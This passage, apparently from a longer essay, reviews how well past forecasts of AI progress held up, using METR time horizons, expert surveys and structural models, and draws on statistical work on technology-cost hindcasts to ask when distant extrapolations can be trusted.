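METR's November figure was about 40 hours, which matched the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast with six weeks of the year left. That forecast was too low, but a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result that high one time in five. The revised forecast looks too high so far, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's latest rate. By reacting to a single noisy measurement, Cotra seems to have replaced a moderate error with a larger one in the opposite direction.

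Even this score is provisional. Cotra's 100-hour figure referred to tasks like those METR used in February, if METR could still measure them. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Cotra thought horizons on very precisely specified software projects were already above 100 hours in February.

Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That estimate includes every cause of the acceleration, and counting only AI's share, as Greenblatt did, lowers it to about 1.7, still well above his range. Bot Mutiny reports a lower METR estimate of 1.4 for all companies' models together, and the same adjustment lowers that to 1.32, just above his range. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but nobody outside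 Anthropic can tell with much confidence how far off it was.

Greenblatt overestimated AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he describes having found the case for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. The best model that November had a horizon of about five hours. The error went the other way in 2026, when Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reversed an earlier expectation that progress that year would be a bit slower than in 2025.

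### Trend lines, judgement and structural models

Simple trend lines have been more accurate than one might expect. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend line either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on MATH.

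Forecasters must also choose which data to fit a trend line to, and that choice can matter more than any later judgement. In March 2025, METR's original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months for all models since 2019 and about four months for models from 2024 onward. The best model's time horizon was then about one hour. Over the 21 months to November 2026, the slower rate gives 8 hours and the faster one about 38. A compromise of five months would have given 18 hours. The actual result was 40 hours, very close to the faster projection, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

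In a survey of 421 people, expert judgement predicted 2025 AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
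| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to rise quickly to the ceiling once they reached the steep part of an S-curve, so their forecasts were too high.

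The same people did far worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many respondents also underestimated growth, assuming revenue would double or triple when it grew about 4.8-fold.

Knowledge of AI seems to help people forecast its progress. On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the subject experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Over the whole tournament, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

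Structural models, which simulate the causes of progress, have the weakest record so far, though only a few have produced forecasts that can be checked. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even the fastest version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they infer for November 2026. Ge and colleagues used a two-part model to predict a plateau, which has not appeared. Structural models can represent feedback, which straight-line extrapolation leaves out, but the AI Futures Model's many uncertain inputs gave it many ways to be wrong about when that feedback would become strong.

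### Why most forecasts were too slow

The largest errors came from trend breaks. Minerva caused the forecast for MATH to fail in 2022, and the faster trend since 2024 affected many forecasts for 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his predictions often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Predicting the midpoint is a sensible way to handle that uncertainty, but it will usually miss because progress tends to follow one trend or the other.

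The scale also contributed to his errors. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles a system's odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and then expects 10% to become 12% is using a straight line where an S-curve fits better. A forecaster could have avoided this error about the slope without knowing about any new method.

Counting each miss separately overstates the evidence for a general bias. Minerva surprised dozens of forecasters, but it was one event. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, coding and computer security at about the same time, so the misses on those benchmarks are also closely related. There may have been only two or three independent surprises since 2021. All of them made progress faster, which is some reason to expect the next one to do the same, but there are too few cases to establish a rule.

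Most forecasts that were too fast, such as *AI 2027*, came from people who already expected rapid progress. Company leaders were also a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

People sometimes disagree about whether a predicted event has happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks researchers' predictions from an expert survey, calls the grading "hard and subjective". It judges that AI could not yet translate as well as a fluent amateur, though many users of translation software would have disagreed. Naam similarly argues that forecasts of task length look reasonable when compared with METR's tests but far too high when compared with work inside OpenAI and Google.

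### Which forecasts get checked

Any tally of failed forecasts made now will include too many that were too slow, because a slow forecast is proved wrong as soon as the event happens, while a fast one can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. The researchers' median of 2054 for a Millennium-type problem was already wrong in 2026, but a prediction that a machine will outperform every scientist by 2030 can't be counted as a miss until 2031. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and finds that four are still open or too early to judge. Of the other four, it finds three on track and one wrong.

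Famous forecasts are not a random sample either. Daniel Kokotajlo became well known largely because of "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it later read like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and its success is largely why people paid attention to *AI 2027*. He may well be an unusually good forecaster, but luck could also produce a success like this. If 200 people had written such scenarios and each had a 2% chance of being roughly right by luck, about four would now look prescient, and few people would remember the other 196.

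The annual State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them in the next edition, so its record includes the misses. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The forecasters grade their own predictions, and the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were.

### From one year ahead to ten

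Apart from the solved research problems, these forecasts concern abilities within or near the human range. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed. The long straight-line trend in chess ratings did continue well past human level, but it was reconstructed afterwards, and there is no record of anyone in 2006 using it to make a forecast.

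Accuracy over a few years is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that the two groups can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean.

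The most important disagreements are about steps that no result has yet tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic but argues that this is no evidence about the next step, from automated AI research to systems that outperform experts in every field. That step might require data from other fields that AI researchers can't easily collect, so someone who predicted the speed-up perfectly could still be wrong about what follows.

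Small errors in a forecast's growth rate also matter more the further ahead it extends. Cotra's January forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every 5.8 months, but it doubled about every four. If both rates continued, the horizons would differ by a factor of less than two after one year, which is within the usual error of a single measurement, and by a factor of more than 20 after five years.

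## Under what conditions can a distant extrapolation be trusted?

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show how fast errors grow over a decade. Political scientists and economists have studied the same problem using longer records.

### Curves that agree only near the data

Suppose a study finds that each extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000. Extending the same straight line implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000. King and Zeng use this example in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006) to point out that a statistical model gives an answer at any distance from the data, without any indication that the answer has become silly. The confidence interval widens with distance, but its calculation assumes that the curve has the right shape. They show a straight line and a quadratic curve that are indistinguishable within the range of the data, but further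 out the quadratic lies well outside the line's confidence interval.

They also prove how large such a disagreement can get. Take two curves, g₁ and g₂, that agree at a point x* within the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes they can have. At any other point x,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|

The largest possible disagreement between two curves, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated. Suppose two curves for the time horizon agree today, and each can rise by zero to four doublings a year. After one year they can differ by up to four doublings, a factor of 16, and after five years by up to 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. The formula allows twice as many doublings because it lets one curve fall while the other rises. Some AI forecasters use curves that become infinite at a finite date, and for these no such limit exists. King and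 Zeng conclude that searching for a better-fitting curve is futile without better data, a better theory or a less distant question.

One way to tell whether a question requires extrapolation is to check whether it falls outside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Suppose a data set runs from a 2019 model trained with 10²¹ operations to a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶, and computation rises steadily in between. A 2026 model trained with 10²¹ operations is outside that shape, even though the data include both that year and that amount of computation.

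King and Zeng applied the test to 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year, and asked what would happen if each democracy became an autocracy and each autocracy a democracy. Answering required extrapolation for 71.6% of the records. A hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside the hull, but an autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside because the data included similar autocracies.

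Any forecast plotted against the calendar fails this test, since future dates are never in the data. For these forecasts, it is more informative to measure how far the forecast date is from the data. Under King and Zeng's rule of thumb, an observation is nearby if its distance from the point being forecast is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. If AI models were spread evenly over seven years, the average pair would be 2.3 years apart, so a forecast for more than 2.3 years after the latest model would have no nearby data.

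### How error grows with distance

A forecast can miss even when the curve has the right shape. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

Let s² be the variance of one year's shock, and suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past steps. Over the next τ steps, new shocks add a variance of s²τ. The estimated drift has a variance of s²/m, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by τ, which adds s²τ²/m. In total,

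forecast variance = s²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the result for m = 7.

| Steps ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s² | 0.1 s² | 1.07 s |
| 3 | 3.0 s² | 1.3 s² | 2.1 s |
| 7 | 7.0 s² | 7.0 s² | 3.7 s |
| 14 | 14.0 s² | 28.0 s² | 6.5 s |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point the error from the drift is larger, and the standard error grows almost in proportion to the forecast distance.

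### Hindcasts of technology costs

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by fitting it only to the data available at some past date, then comparing its forecasts with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The most accurate rule was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors in its forecasts.

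Forecast errors grew steadily with distance into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the uncertainty grew from a factor of two to about five in either direction.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for those runs raises the standard error seven steps ahead from 3.7s to about 4.9s. Having to estimate s from the same seven steps raises it further, to about 6s.

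For example, if the time horizon grows by 2.8 doublings a year and s is one doubling, an error of 6s seven years ahead is a factor of 64 in the horizon. That error shifts the forecast date by only about two years, so the date could still be useful.

The hindcasts are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how accurate forecasts would have been. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They used the whole record to decide which to drop, and a forecaster at the time would not have had it. Even among the remaining technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than predicted. By contrast, in a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), every method tended to predict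 slower cost reductions than occurred.

Applying these results to AI is itself an extrapolation. The fastest improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data was in DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, whereas METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

The formula also assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks stay the same, though it does account for random shocks and for error in estimating the drift. Suppose the drift takes a random step each year, with a standard deviation of 0.3s. This adds only 0.09s² to the variance one year ahead, which is too little to notice, but it adds 12.6s² at seven years and nearly doubles the total. Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden breaks in trend, but their data contain several, so the measured errors include the effect of breaks of the usual size and frequency.

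Ho and colleagues found a large break in the trend of their AI capability score in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast at the old slope would have been about one unit, or roughly 24 ECI points, too low after three years. New breaks are hard to confirm quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

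### Gaps in the public record of AI

Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's August 2026 audit had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. METR had measured 26 of the closed models, but 19 of those had no compute estimate. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, since companies choose what to disclose.

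The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, whose time-horizon work produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 at once. Costa calculates that the record is about as varied as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. These figures describe only the systems Costa selected.

Costa also checked whether METR's version 1.1 changed every horizon by the same factor. If it had, a plot of the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones would have a slope of 1. For the seven systems measured on both versions, the slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old scale is a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.21 gives 137 days, so the change in scale accounts for most of the drop to the 131 days that METR found with the new tasks.

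Seven systems is a small sample, and the interval almost includes 1. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems. A comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, was even less conclusive. The slope for six systems was 0.98 when Costa used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, but 1.31 with plain percentages.

Few distant AI forecasts meet all of the conditions below, and many meet some of them only in part.

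### A stable measure

A distant extrapolation is more trustworthy when the measure stays the same, because a forecaster can otherwise mistake a change in the measure for progress. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same today as in 1950, but televisions have changed, so their falling price understates how much they have improved. Chess comes close to meeting this condition because its rules stay the same.

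A distant extrapolation needs a measure whose scale stays the same, and time horizons do not meet this condition over long periods. When METR joined its old results for models from before 2023 to results from the newer tasks, the trend became slightly less straight. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of the test as nearly saturated about a month after its release. A forecast of 15 more doublings would probably outlast several versions. If each new version stretched the scale by a fifth, as version 1.1 seems to have done, the measured growth rate would keep changing for reasons unrelated to AI.

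### A known mechanism

A forecaster who knows why a curve has its shape has a reason, independent of the fit, to extend it. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a later reply to critics, King and Zeng accept that a researcher who knows the exact form of the process can rely on it far from the data, but they add that researchers usually don't know it.

The scaling law for training loss partly meets this condition. It relates loss to things that plausibly cause it, although researchers still disagree about why the law holds. The trend in time horizons meets the condition much less well, because it relates time horizons to release dates, which do not cause them to grow. The line stays straight only if the real causes keep changing at the right pace.

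Writing the causes down as equations does not by itself make a distant extrapolation trustworthy. The AI Futures Model describes a mechanism in detail, but many of its numbers are judgements. The combined formula in the cost hindcasts included more causes than Wright's law or Moore's law, yet predicted worse than either.

### Drivers that can continue

A trend lasts only as long as its cause. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's and Moore's laws gave similar forecasts because production had grown exponentially in nearly every case. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every three years. Both laws then predict that cost will fall to 41% of its present level in 12 years. If production starts to double only every six years, Wright's law predicts 64%, while Moore's law still predicts 41% because it depends only on time.

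A forecaster who plots AI ability against time takes the same risk with computation, because its growth could slow. Suppose a training run costs $200 million, the computation used per run grows tenfold every 1.2 years, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. Five years later, a run would cost about $550 billion. Few companies could pay that even once, so growth in computation would have to slow within the period many forecasts cover.

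If training computation stopped growing, ability would probably keep rising, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add roughly 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 units from all causes. That estimate may be too high if finding better algorithms also takes growing amounts of computation, though AI systems that do research could speed up progress. The condition therefore fails for computation, and nobody knows whether it holds for algorithms.

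### Independent measures that agree

Agreement between measures is useful only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Averaging four measures halves the standard error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecast supported by both laws is little more trustworthy than a forecast from one.

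The ECI and the time horizon agree well, and both show an acceleration in 2024. But the acceleration may come from a measurement flaw that Lewis suspects they share, and it did not appear in Epoch AI's WeirdML index.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates for general AI. Sarma and colleagues draw some confidence from this agreement, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets have often seen the same charts. Measures from outside AI testing, such as the number of security flaws that AI finds or what customers pay for its work, would add more evidence, although they have problems too.

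### Success on held-out larger cases

Correct predictions well beyond the data used to fit a curve are stronger evidence for it than a good fit to that data. Jones's Hex experiment produced such predictions, as did OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computation.

How far an extrapolation can be trusted depends partly on how far ahead it has been tested. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and successfully predicted the numbers up to 2018. Four years is a short test for a curve based on 44 years of data, and it provides little evidence that the curve will hold for another 44.

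Extrapolation of the time horizon has passed one fairly long test: the faster of METR's two published rates correctly implied 5.3 doublings between March 2025 and November 2026. Reaching a time horizon of one working year would take another 5.6 doublings, which is about as far. A thousand working years would take 15.6 doublings, and no test has covered anything like that distance. The success is also less impressive than it looks in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which of the two rates would be right.

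Ho and colleagues ran a less successful test. When they fitted their capability trend only to models released before September 2024, it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, a type absent from the data used to fit the trend.

### A target in the units measured

A forecast stated in the same units as the data needs no conversion, and anyone can check it later. An example is "a 50% time horizon of 160 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks by the end of 2027." The forecast "AI will outperform the best scientists" has to be converted from a time horizon or ECI score, and no data exist to test which horizon or score it would require.

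Vague targets also make forecasts unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey asks its question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same.

Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study in which the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A trend in hours of software work therefore can't simply be read as a trend in hours of legal or medical work. Someone who wants to forecast AI lawyers would do better to start scoring AI systems on legal work now, with partial credit, and extend that trend once there are enough results.
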